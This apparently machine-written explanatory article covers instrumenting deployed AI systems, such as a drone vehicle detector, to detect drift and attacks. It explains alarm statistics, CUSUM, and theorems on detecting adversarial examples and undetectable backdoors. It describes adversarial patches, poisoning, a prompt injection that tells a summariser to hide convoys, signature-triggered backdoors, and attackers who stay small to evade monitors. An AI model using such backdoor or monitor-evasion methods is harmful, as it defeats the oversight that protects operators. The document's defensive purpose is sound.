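# Instrumenting fielded AI systems to detect attacks and failing performance and to warn their users

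## What it means to instrument an AI system in the field

An AI model learns from examples, and engineers test it on further examples before they release it. After release, it works on data that nobody has checked. Instrumenting a fielded system means attaching measuring components to it, much as a car has an oil-pressure gauge, so that somebody finds out when the system starts to fail or comes under attack. Each component, called a monitor, computes a score for how likely either problem is.

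The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, uses a much wider definition. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define monitoring as "any type of measurement", possibly continuous, of an AI system and the components it directly interacts with. "Post-deployment" is the period after the system goes into "at least partial working operation". Their six categories of monitoring extend to legal compliance and human flourishing. The two most relevant here are functionality (whether the system still works as intended) and security (whether it is safe from attack and misuse). NIST's definition would include a quarterly user survey, even though such a survey would be too slow to warn users in time.

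The running example is a small drone that films a road from about 60 metres up. A vision model, the detector, draws a box around each thing it classes as a vehicle in each video frame and gives the box a confidence between 0 and 1. A human operator on the ground watches the boxes and decides where to fly next and what to report. The operator is the end-user, the person who acts on the system's output, as opposed to the engineers who maintain it. A frame with no boxes is ambiguous because the detector gives the same output whether the road is empty or it has missed a truck.

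### From signal to fallback

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a monitor for a detector that finds runways in pictures from landing aircraft, and the same design would suit the drone. Its signal, meaning what it measures, is four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. The monitor gives each measurement a score for how rare that value is among the training images. A threshold sets how rare is too rare, for instance the most extreme 1 per cent. If any of the four properties crosses its threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

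An alarm is a decision made inside a computer, and an alert is the message a person receives because of it. The alert might be a red border around the video, a tone in a headset, or a log entry that goes unread for days. The fallback is what the system or its user does next. The operator might ignore the boxes and search the raw video by eye, or the drone might fly a second pass.

Designers can neglect this last step; a participant in a NIST workshop said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor finds an anomaly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, has designers write down, for every monitored condition, the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and the person or body responsible for resolving the event. The deadline matters because an intervention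 needs enough lead time to switch control and then correct the problem, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls physical machines, points out. An alarm that comes after the drone has passed the truck can only help with reviewing the flight afterwards.

Setting the threshold means trading missed failures against false alarms, and the runway experiment shows how poor the trade-off can be. Dario and colleagues ran three monitors in series on 2,212 synthetic landing images. Out of every 1,000 images, the detector got 202 wrong. The monitors rejected 97 of those and let 105 through, but they also rejected 311 images that the detector had got right. The false alarm rate (the share of normal cases that set off an alarm) was therefore 39 per cent, and the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) was 24 per cent. Dario and colleagues judge this insufficient for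 safety-critical use. In automated driving, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes how such errors make the driving function disengage repeatedly at the fallback step, so the driver has to keep taking over.

False alarms are a bigger problem with video. At 25 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per frame would produce 15 false alarms a minute. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so in practice the alarms would come in clumps, and a sensible design would wait for several odd frames in a row before alerting anyone. Waiting lengthens the detection delay, the time between the start of a problem and the alarm.

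Operators, commanders and engineers can also use the same alarm in different ways. The operator can act within seconds but cannot repair the model. A commander who sees alerts from four drones over one valley can infer what no single operator could, that someone there may be hiding vehicles from the detector. The commander can then send another kind of sensor or tell other units not to trust a screen that shows no vehicles. Engineers can trace the cause, retrain the model or go back to an earlier version, but none of this is likely to help the flight in progress. Monitoring is usually described in terms of what it does for engineers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and industry sources, describes it as a stage of software operations that detects problems in production and alerts engineers.

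### What can go wrong

Many failures involve no attacker. Drift is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in the relation between its inputs and the right answers. In covariate shift, also known as data drift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, as when a detector trained on summer footage has to work in snow. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) added simulated snow, rain, fog, autumn colours and changes of light to the test images of an aerial car detector. Its mean average precision (a standard accuracy score for detectors, out of 100) fell from 56 to 34.

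Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If headquarters decides that burnt-out wrecks no longer count as vehicles, footage that looks exactly like last week's now has different correct answers. A monitor that measures only the images cannot detect this. Dario and colleagues also distinguish semantic shift, where the scene contains something new, such as a type of vehicle that did not exist when the engineers collected their data. Much drift does no damage. Only harmful shift, which lowers accuracy beyond a stated tolerance, is worth an alert.

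Sensors and software also fail. If the video link freezes, for example, the detector can keep drawing a box around a truck that drove off a minute ago. *Physical AI* lists stale data, overheating processors and cameras that drift out of calibration among the faults that lightweight health checks can find.

Attackers have several ways in:

- An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong. An intruder on the video link changes pixels too slightly for the operator to see, and the boxes vanish.
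- An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern that someone places in the scene to mislead a vision model. A driver tapes a printed sheet to the roof of a truck.
- Poisoning is tampering with training data or with the model itself. Someone slips aerial photographs with trucks labelled as sheds into a public collection that the engineers later use.
- A backdoor makes the model fail only when a chosen trigger appears. The detector works well except on vehicles with a small orange square on the bonnet.
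- Sensor spoofing feeds a sensor false readings. A transmitter imitates satellite navigation signals, and every vehicle shows up a kilometre east of where it is.
- Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a language model reads. A model that summarises field reports for the operator meets a line telling it to leave out any convoy.

The most direct evidence for the drone example concerns patches. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) was an early attempt to hide cars from aerial detection with printed patterns on or around them. The researchers put printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs and filmed them from a building at about 40 metres (ten storeys up) and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector's confidence dropped to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level from the building, and to between 21 and 75 per cent from the drone.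 The patch worked much less well in direct sun than in shade. The experiment used only three cars. It also gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, so it is a fairly pessimistic test of how well the detector resists attack.

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) notes that the camouflage net is the older way to hide from a drone. A net also hides a truck from the operator, but a truck with a patch on its roof is still visible to anyone who looks at the raw video, so a timely alert and a very simple fallback could defeat the attack. An attacker can also put the pattern on the camera. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) describes a translucent patch on a lens that stopped an automated driving system from detecting a traffic sign.

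The value of testing a monitor depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the defence. In a study of car detection from a fixed aerial camera, *ARMOR* (2026) distinguishes attackers who design a patch without knowledge of the defence from those who carry out an adaptive attack, using details of the defence to optimise the patch directly against it. A monitor that catches every ordinary patch may still miss one designed to evade both the detector and the monitor.

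### What a monitor can measure

Six kinds of signal are available, and each has a characteristic blind spot.

| Signal | In the drone system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Brightness and blur of the frame; altitude and camera angle against the range the designers specified | Cannot separate harmful change from harmless change |
| Confidence and internal activity | Low confidence; patterns of activity inside the network unlike those behind correct detections | A disturbance that upsets the model can upset this signal too |
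| Outputs | Boxes that flicker, or a "car" the size of a house | A vehicle that the detector never boxes leaves nothing to check |
| Agreement with other sensors or models | A thermal camera or a second detector finds a truck where the first finds none | Extra weight, power and cost; both may share a flaw |
| Query history | Hundreds of nearly identical images from one account, if outsiders can send images to the model | No trace if the attacker practises on a private copy |
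| Delayed ground truth | An analyst's count from the recording, days later | Late, partial, or never available |

The monitors in the first two rows fail in opposite ways, as Dario and colleagues found when they corrupted their runway images. Under the mildest random noise, the monitor of image properties caught every error but rejected practically all the images, even though the detector was still right on 68 per cent of them. Under the heaviest noise, the detector failed on 82 per cent of images, and the monitor of internal activity flagged only about 6 per cent of those failures. On clean images, though, the internal monitor caught about as many errors as the image-property monitor, with fewer than half the false rejections. The researchers conclude that input checks should come first, to remove the plainly abnormal images, and that the internal monitor should then check the rest.

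Ground truth, meaning the correct answers, is the only one of the six signals that measures accuracy directly, but it is also the one a fielded system is least likely to have. Nearly half the sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues work without ground truth and use changes in the data, the model's confidence or a second model as proxies. The drone's operator soon learns whether a box marked a real truck by following it up, but may never find out about a truck that got no box.

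Some problems show up only as trends. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives rising uncertainty and more frequent human intervention as signs of a shrinking safety margin, even when no single event counts as a failure. It also lists ways that monitors themselves fail: gaps in coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service, and too many alerts. A monitor needs its own health check because a dead monitor can look the same to the operator as a working one that has detected nothing.

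### Why testing before deployment is not enough

Engineers can find many of these failures before release, but Rao and colleagues give two main reasons why testing before release is not enough. Tests take place in controlled settings that leave out much of the variety of real use, and AI systems often give different outputs for the same input. The limits of controlled testing apply fully to a vehicle detector, because weather, season, altitude, terrain, camera and vehicle type combine in more ways than anyone can film. Inconsistent output is mostly a problem for systems like chatbots, since a vehicle detector will normally draw the same boxes if it processes the same frame twice.

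Even a dataset made for a task can include many examples outside the conditions that the task specifies. Dario and colleagues compared a public set of 12,212 runway training images with the range of positions and angles specified for their landing task, and found that only 64 per cent fell within it.

Other failures arise only after testing. A component may break in its second year, or an attacker may study the system in use and print a new adversarial patch. Monitoring is easier than testing in that it has to cover only the conditions that actually occur, but harder in that the correct answers, which testers have, are usually unavailable.

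### Where the demand comes from

Official US policy now calls for such monitors. Under the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, all AI in safety-critical or homeland security applications should be "instrumented to detect performance shifts, and alert to potential malicious activities", such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. This covers both natural decline and attack. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have examined the same problem for the Air Force.

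The sentence appears in a section on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, above three recommended actions: a centre for sharing information about threats to AI, guidance to companies on responding to AI-specific vulnerabilities, and the sharing of known vulnerabilities between government and industry. None of the three requires anyone to install a monitor. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported in *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* (2025) that the plan does not explain how the administration will define "safety-critical" and proposes no new spending for the effort. The passage also does not specify whether the alert should go to the drone operator or a distant engineer, or how many false alarms that person should have to tolerate.

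## What can be proved about alarms and their limits

How many false alarms an operator should have to tolerate depends partly on how rare the problem is and how often the monitor errs. The same calculation applies to any drone or detector. Probability theory also limits how quickly a monitor can detect a lasting change, and three further results limit what some kinds of monitor can detect at all.

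### Rare problems and false alarms

Positive predictive value depends on three numbers. The base rate, p, is the share of cases in which something really is wrong. The detection rate, h, is the share of those cases that the monitor catches, and a is the false alarm rate. Then

positive predictive value = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·a)

The top of the fraction counts correct alarms and the bottom counts all alarms.

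Suppose an attacker has manipulated 1 image in 10,000, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of manipulated images with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. A million images (about 11 hours of drone video) contain 100 manipulated ones, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 normal images, or 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 (0.94 per cent) of the 10,094 alarms are correct.

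Catching more attacks would barely help, because even a monitor that found all 100 would be right in only 0.99 per cent of its alarms. For half the alarms to be right, a monitor that catches 95 attacks can raise only 95 false alarms on the 999,900 normal images. That is a false alarm rate of 0.0095 per cent, or about one normal image in 10,500. As a rule of thumb, an alarm is as likely to be right as wrong only when the false alarm rate is about as low as the base rate. Axelsson made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He concluded that, on reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system, and that the rate it needs may be unattainably low.

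The same monitor can have a very different positive predictive value on a different system. Improving a model makes the alarms about it less trustworthy, unless the monitor improves too. The runway monitors of Dario and colleagues were right in 24 per cent of their alarms when the detector they monitored was wrong on one image in five. If engineers improved that detector until it was wrong on one image in a hundred, and the monitors kept the same detection and false alarm rates, only 1.2 per cent of alarms would be right.

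### Where to put the threshold

A monitor with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. People put up with smoke alarms that are mostly set off by cooking, because checking the kitchen takes little effort and a missed fire can do serious harm. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, gives a rule for setting the alarm threshold based on this trade-off.

Say the monitor has computed a score for one image. The likelihood ratio, L, is the probability of that score if something is wrong, divided by its probability if all is well. Let q be the probability that something is wrong, given the score. Staying silent has an expected cost of q·C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of missing a real problem. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − q)·C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

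q·C_miss > (1 − q)·C_false

By Bayes' rule, the odds that something is wrong after seeing the score equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio: q/(1 − q) = L·p/(1 − p). Substituting this and rearranging gives the rule, which is to raise an alarm when

L > (1 − p)·C_false / (p·C_miss)

If 1 image in 10,000 is manipulated and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, a score justifies an alarm only if it is at least 9,999 times as probable under attack as under normal conditions. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, a ratio of about 10 is enough. The monitor in the example above gives only a yes or a no, and its alarms have a likelihood ratio of 95 (95 per cent divided by 1 per cent). They are worth acting on if a miss is more than about 105 times as bad as a false alarm, even though fewer than one in a hundred is right. A difference that large is plausible if the operator only has to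 glance at the raw video and a missed truck could mean an ambush. It is much less plausible if every alarm ends the flight.

For any false alarm rate the designer will accept, a threshold on the likelihood ratio catches the largest share of real problems that any method using the same data can catch. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the field, gives as the starting point for the theory of detecting changes. But the lemma assumes that the designer knows how scores behave under attack, which is usually unknown.

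The costs and the base rate are also uncertain. An estimate of p that is ten times too low makes the threshold about ten times too high, and for attacks p can change because the attacker chooses when to strike. The rule also assigns every false alarm the same cost, which would be wrong if people respond more slowly or less often after many false alerts (the cry-wolf effect). C_miss should include only the harm that a timely alarm would prevent, so an alarm has no benefit if the operator can do nothing about the problem.

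### Adding up evidence over time

Because so few signals are right, acting on every one wastes effort, but ignoring them all means missing real problems. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for network security as a compromise. Waiting makes sense when a problem lasts, as snow on the ground or a scratched lens does, because a monitor can combine weak evidence from many observations until the total is strong.

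The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician Page introduced in 1954. It works like this:

1. Take a new observation, such as the average brightness of the last minute of video, and compute the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The result is positive if the observation fits a changed world better than the normal one, and negative if it fits worse.
2. Add the result to a running total.
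3. If the total has dropped below zero, reset it to zero. Otherwise a long normal period would build up a large negative balance, and a real change would have to cancel it before the total could rise.
4. If the total has reached a threshold b, raise an alarm.

For example, brightness can be measured in standard deviations from its normal average. The readings follow a bell curve, and the change to be detected would raise their average from 0 to 0.316. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then 0.316 times the reading, minus 0.05. A reading of 1.0 adds 0.27 to the total, and a reading of 0.2 adds 0.01. A third reading of −1.5 subtracts 0.52, which takes the total below zero, so CUSUM resets it to zero.

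In normal conditions the total keeps falling back to zero. After the change it climbs, and its average gain per observation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. If f₀ is the distribution before the change and f₁ the one after it, then

D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(x) ln( f₁(x)/f₀(x) ) dx

For the brightness example D works out at about 0.05. The total needs to climb to b at a rate of D per observation, so the detection delay is about b/D. A false alarm requires normal data to look, by luck, about e^b times as probable under the change as without it, and the average time before that happens grows in proportion to e^b. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives both formulas. Together they yield the approximation

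detection delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / D

With one observation a minute, one false alarm a day means one per 1,440 observations. The natural logarithm of 1,440 is 7.27, and dividing it by 0.05 gives a delay of 145 minutes, or 2.4 hours. One false alarm a year means one per 525,600 observations, and the same calculation gives 263 minutes, or 4.4 hours. Cutting false alarms by a factor of 365 therefore adds only about two hours of delay.

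| Divergence per observation | Delay at one false alarm a day | Delay at one a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (a very slight change) | 24 hours | 44 hours |
| 0.05 | 2.4 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 0.5 (average moves by one standard deviation) | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |

The size of the change matters far more than the strictness of the threshold. Even the 2.4 hours would be too long for a single drone flight, but it could suit a unit that pools readings from a season of flights, or a hospital model that runs all day.

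The hours in the table are rough because the approximation ignores constant factors. For the brightness example, a finer calculation shortens both delays by a little over an hour, so the gap between them stays at about two hours. The approximation also assumes independent observations. Two frames filmed a twenty-fifth of a second apart are nearly the same observation, so sampling faster doesn't speed up detection in proportion. Finally, the approximation assumes that the designer knows f₁, but a monitor tuned to dimming may be slow to detect glare.

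According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, he produced the first worst-case theory of the problem in 1971. He showed that, under these assumptions, CUSUM comes close to the smallest worst-case delay possible for a given minimum average time between false alarms. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard.

But an attacker who controls the size of the change can exploit the formula by keeping D very small, since halving D doubles the delay. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) analyses this kind of attacker. A small change usually also does less damage per hour, so the attacker has to choose between doing harm quickly and staying hidden.

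None of this helps against a single manipulated input. Two hours of extra delay cut false alarms 365-fold because more than a hundred further observations arrived in that time, each adding a little evidence. If an intruder alters one image, the monitor gets only one score, so the only way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold and miss more attacks. Take the monitor that catches 95 per cent of manipulated images with a 1 per cent false alarm rate, and suppose that its scores follow bell curves of equal spread for normal and manipulated images. Raising the threshold until half its alarms are right cuts its detection rate to about 54 per cent. A patch on a truck is an intermediate case. It appears in hundreds of frames, but they all show much the same patch from much the same angle, so together they carry less evidence than hundreds of independent images would.

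### Watching many features at once

Engineers rarely watch one number. They may track a hundred features of the incoming data, such as brightness, contrast, altitude and the number of boxes per frame, and test each one every day for a change. If each test has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, a hundred tests produce one false alarm a day on average, even when nothing has changed. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. At the common 5 per cent level, the average is five a day and a quiet day is a rarity, at 0.6 per cent. (Whether real drift detectors keep to their nominal rates is a separate matter for experiments.)

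Features usually change together. A cloud, for example, changes brightness, contrast and colour at once. This correlation doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them arrive in bursts, with more quiet days in between.

The usual fix is to divide the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. To have one false alarm a year from a hundred features tested daily, each feature's test may raise a false alarm only once in 36,500 days. A test that looks at each day's data afresh will miss many small changes under such a strict standard. CUSUM is affected less. When a hundred CUSUM totals run side by side, each must raise false alarms a hundred times less often, which adds ln(100)/D to the delay. At a divergence of 0.05 and one observation a minute, that's another 92 minutes. Better methods exist for a change that shows up faintly in many features at once, and *Multi-stream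 Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reviews the theory of monitoring many streams together.

### Changes that leave the inputs as they were

All these calculations assume that the monitor's score behaves differently when something is wrong, and sometimes it can't. For example, the decision by headquarters to stop counting burnt-out wrecks as vehicles doesn't change the distribution of the images. The detector computes its boxes, confidence and internal activity from those images, so their distributions don't change either. Everything a monitor could measure without ground truth is therefore exactly as likely after the decision as before it.

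An alarm rule depends only on what the monitor measures. If the measurements have the same distribution in both situations, the rule raises alarms equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate and its alarms carry no information. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so the KL divergence in the delay formula is zero and the delay is infinite. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) notes that the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The result holds however great the damage is. If every vehicle on the road were a wreck, every box would be wrong and the monitor would register no change.

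The argument holds only if the monitor sees nothing but the inputs and things computed from them, and the inputs don't change at all. In practice, when the right answers change, the inputs often change somewhat too, as they would with a new kind of wreck or wrecks in new places. The monitor could then flag the change, but it still couldn't determine whether the change had made the detector less accurate.

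If engineers assume that the right answer for each input stays fixed, they can estimate how accuracy changes as the mix of inputs changes, but the estimate fails when that assumption is false. They can also add a sensor to distinguish cases that look alike. A thermal camera might distinguish a wreck from a truck with a warm engine, though not from one that has been parked all night. If only the definition has changed, no sensor can detect the change, so someone has to tell the engineers.

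The most dependable remedy is to collect some correct answers, and CUSUM can estimate how many are needed. Suppose an analyst checks whether the detector was right on 20 randomly chosen frames a day, and its error rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent. The KL divergence between the new and old error distributions is about 0.021 per checked frame. If the designer accepts one false alarm a year, detection takes about 430 checked frames, or three weeks. If the error rate jumps to 25 per cent instead, detection takes about 40 frames, or two days. A modest number of spot checks can therefore catch a serious failure that no amount of unlabelled video would reveal, but not during the flight in which it begins.

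### Spotting altered images is nearly as hard as reading them

A natural defense against adversarial examples is to leave the vulnerable model unchanged and add a monitor that rejects suspicious inputs. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detecting whether someone has tampered with an image is closely tied to working out what the original showed, even though detection sounds easier.

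In his setting, a classifier labels every image, while a detector may either label an image or reject it. (This "detector" includes the monitor, unlike the drone's vehicle detector.) The attacker may alter an image by up to a distance ε, for instance by changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps. The detector is robust on a clean image if it labels that image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε. Rejecting the clean image counts as a failure, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything.

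Tramèr shows how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects an image and withstands attacks of up to half the distance, ε/2. The classifier runs the detector on the image and uses the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 for one the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives it. If there is none, the classifier guesses.

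The argument starts with a clean image x on which the detector is robust. The attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂.

- If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x and the detector is robust there.
- If the detector rejects x̂, the search is bound to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may come up with some other image x′ instead. But x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, which is within ε/2 of x, so x′ is at most ε from x. The detector accepted x′, and within that distance every label it gives is correct.

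Either way, the classifier is right, so it is robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at ε. It also makes no more errors on clean images than the detector did. The same reasoning shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Conversely, a similar construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier labels any image within ε/2 of it differently. This may make it reject more clean images, causing false alarms.

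The constructed classifier is impractically slow because there are far too many images within ε/2 to search them all, and nobody knows an efficient shortcut for a neural network. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a good detector. How strongly it counts against one depends on whether unlimited computing time at the moment of use would make robust classification much easier. Tramèr says this is unknown but doubts it, because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of training data than by a lack of computing power, and his construction uses no additional data. On this view, a claim to have built a very robust detector deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have built a very robust classifier.

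He applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best that existed in 2021. One detector, tested on small colour photographs, was reported to be 75 per cent accurate against attacks of a given size. That implied a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy against attacks half that size, where the best known classifier reached only 30 per cent. Another detector was reported to work against changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit, which would let an attacker replace a 3 with an 8.

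The most likely explanation is that most of the 14 teams had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), and the theorem's worst case represents an adaptive attack. When robustness is mathematically guaranteed, the factor of two appears almost exactly. Tramèr cites a classifier with guaranteed accuracy of 39 per cent against changes of 4 brightness steps, and a detector with 37 per cent against changes of 8.

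The proof needs a measure of distance in which going from x to x′ through x̂ is never shorter than going directly. The usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjoining pixels a patch covers, doesn't meet this condition. If one small patch in the top left corner turns x into x̂, and another in the bottom right turns x̂ into x′, then x and x′ differ in two distant places, and no single patch of twice the size would cover both. Tramèr leaves patches as an open problem, so the theorem gives no direct reason to expect that detecting a printed sheet on a truck roof is as hard as classifying the image correctly despite it.

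A monitor may also have a more modest aim, such as catching attackers who don't know it is there. The theorem still applies if we add a thermal camera that the attacker can't reach, but the camera makes both detection and classification easier, because a classifier could use the thermal picture too.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that buyers can't rely on examining a model before deployment, however thoroughly, to rule out tampering by a malicious seller, if certain standard assumptions of cryptography hold. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans, and the company could then sell applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval. The paper gives two main ways to build such a backdoor, which need different assumptions.

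One backdoor construction works on any classifier. In a simplified version, the attacker divides the pixels of a video frame into 2,048 groups and secretly assigns "odd" or "even" to each group. A small extra circuit in the network counts the pixels with an odd brightness value in each group and checks whether that count is odd or even. If the results match the attacker's whole pattern, the circuit overrides the network's output with whatever the attacker wants. An ordinary frame matches with probability 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸, so no realistic amount of testing will trigger the circuit. The attacker can make any frame match by changing the brightness of at most one pixel per group by a single step, which in a high-definition frame is at most about one pixel in a thousand.

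An engineer who read the network's code could find this circuit and copy the pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the pattern with a digital signature, which software companies use to prove that an update is theirs. The circuit contains a public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so only the holder of the private key can produce a frame that triggers the backdoor. Someone who can only send frames to the model and look at its answers can't distinguish it from a clean one. An engineer who reads the code may discover that a backdoor exists, but still can't find a frame that triggers it. Further training doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor, because the attacker can build the network so that the usual training method leaves its weights unchanged.

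The other construction hides the backdoor even from a buyer who has the full code, weights and training data. It applies to a simple kind of network with one layer of randomly chosen weights followed by a trained output. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The weights look like ordinary bell-curve noise but have a faint repeating structure along one secret direction. Adding a small fixed pattern to any input flips the sign of every unit in the layer, which flips the model's answer. Because the pattern is always the same, anybody who obtains one input both with and without it can subtract one from the other and use the backdoor too.

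A buyer therefore can't certify a delivered model as robust by inspection alone. A backdoored model can look identical to one with no adversarial examples, even though every input to it has an adversarial example nearby.

The implications for a fielded drone are limited. The fully hidden construction applies to networks with a single hidden layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that modern networks usually undergo. The odd-and-even trick needs exact control over digital pixels. Paint on a truck couldn't set brightness values that precisely, so the attacker would need access to the video link. The theorems also concern examining the model, and don't rule out a monitor that detects the effects of the backdoor when it is used, for example when a thermal camera shows a truck where the detector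 has drawn no box.

#### Do the assumptions still hold?

The signature construction needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but nearly all of modern cryptography assumes they do. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. This has little effect on the construction, since an attacker can use any signature scheme that is still secure.

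The fully hidden construction needs a more specific assumption. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and finding short steps between its points seems to be extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two such problems, SIVP and GapSVP, has no polynomial-time quantum algorithm that works for arbitrary lattices. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.)

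That detail became important on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published new quantum algorithms for lattice problems, found with AI. They work on structured lattices, whose added algebraic structure makes encryption faster. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the best practical attacks had not used this structure before. The new algorithms do, but they help only at sizes far beyond those in use. According to a group of cryptographers, in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest standard systems this way. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream cryptosystems built on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. The assumption behind the hidden backdoor has therefore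 survived, and CIRG regards the findings as meaningful evidence for the security of systems based on unstructured lattices.

Attacks derived from another 2026 result don't contradict the backdoor proof, which assumes only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI both disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation a month later. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under the cryptographer's prompting, uses the refutation to derive attacks on structured lattice problems, with extensions to general ones. These attacks depend on unproved conditions and would take less than exponential time, but still far more than polynomial time.

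Some uncertainty remains because AI companies have also privately told the US government about weaknesses in cryptographic systems now in use. Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that these discoveries are distinct from the published lattice research. The National Security Agency responded by urging a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, much of which rests on lattices. That suggests the weaknesses aren't in lattice-based systems, but outsiders can't check. Goldwasser and colleagues also have a version of the hidden backdoor for a more common type of network unit, the ReLU. Its security rests on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph, which the lattice attacks don't address.

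#### Ways round the result

A buyer can avoid the problem by controlling how the model is made. A contractor can use cryptographic methods to prove that it ran an agreed training procedure correctly. The buyer must also supply or verify the random numbers, because control over them is all the contractor needs to insert the hidden construction. Such proofs take much more computation than the training alone, and they don't help a buyer who relies on the contractor to decide how the model should be trained.

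Another option is to leave any backdoor in place and disrupt its trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a model's answers over many slightly noisy copies of an input cancels any alteration much smaller than the noise. The average stays accurate if the right answers vary smoothly with the input. But an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger alteration, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate on all inputs.

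Defenders are better off when the attacker can only add wrongly labelled examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such a backdoor can't have the one-sided secrecy of a cryptographic signature, which only the key holder can produce. If training on poisoned labels teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret key was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor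 as well as ones that don't, and can't collect the first kind from the field until the attacker has used the trigger there.

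## Laboratory tests of detectors for drift and falling accuracy

The expected number of false alarms from monitoring many features depends on each test keeping to its stated false alarm rate, and experiments show that at least one popular detector misses that rate by a wide margin on small batches. The experiments also point to a more basic problem with monitoring only the data, since many changes in the data do not harm the model and many of its errors occur when the data has not changed.

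### How drift detectors compare old data with new

Drift detectors compare a recent batch of data with a reference sample, usually from the training data. They work without ground truth, so running them takes little effort.

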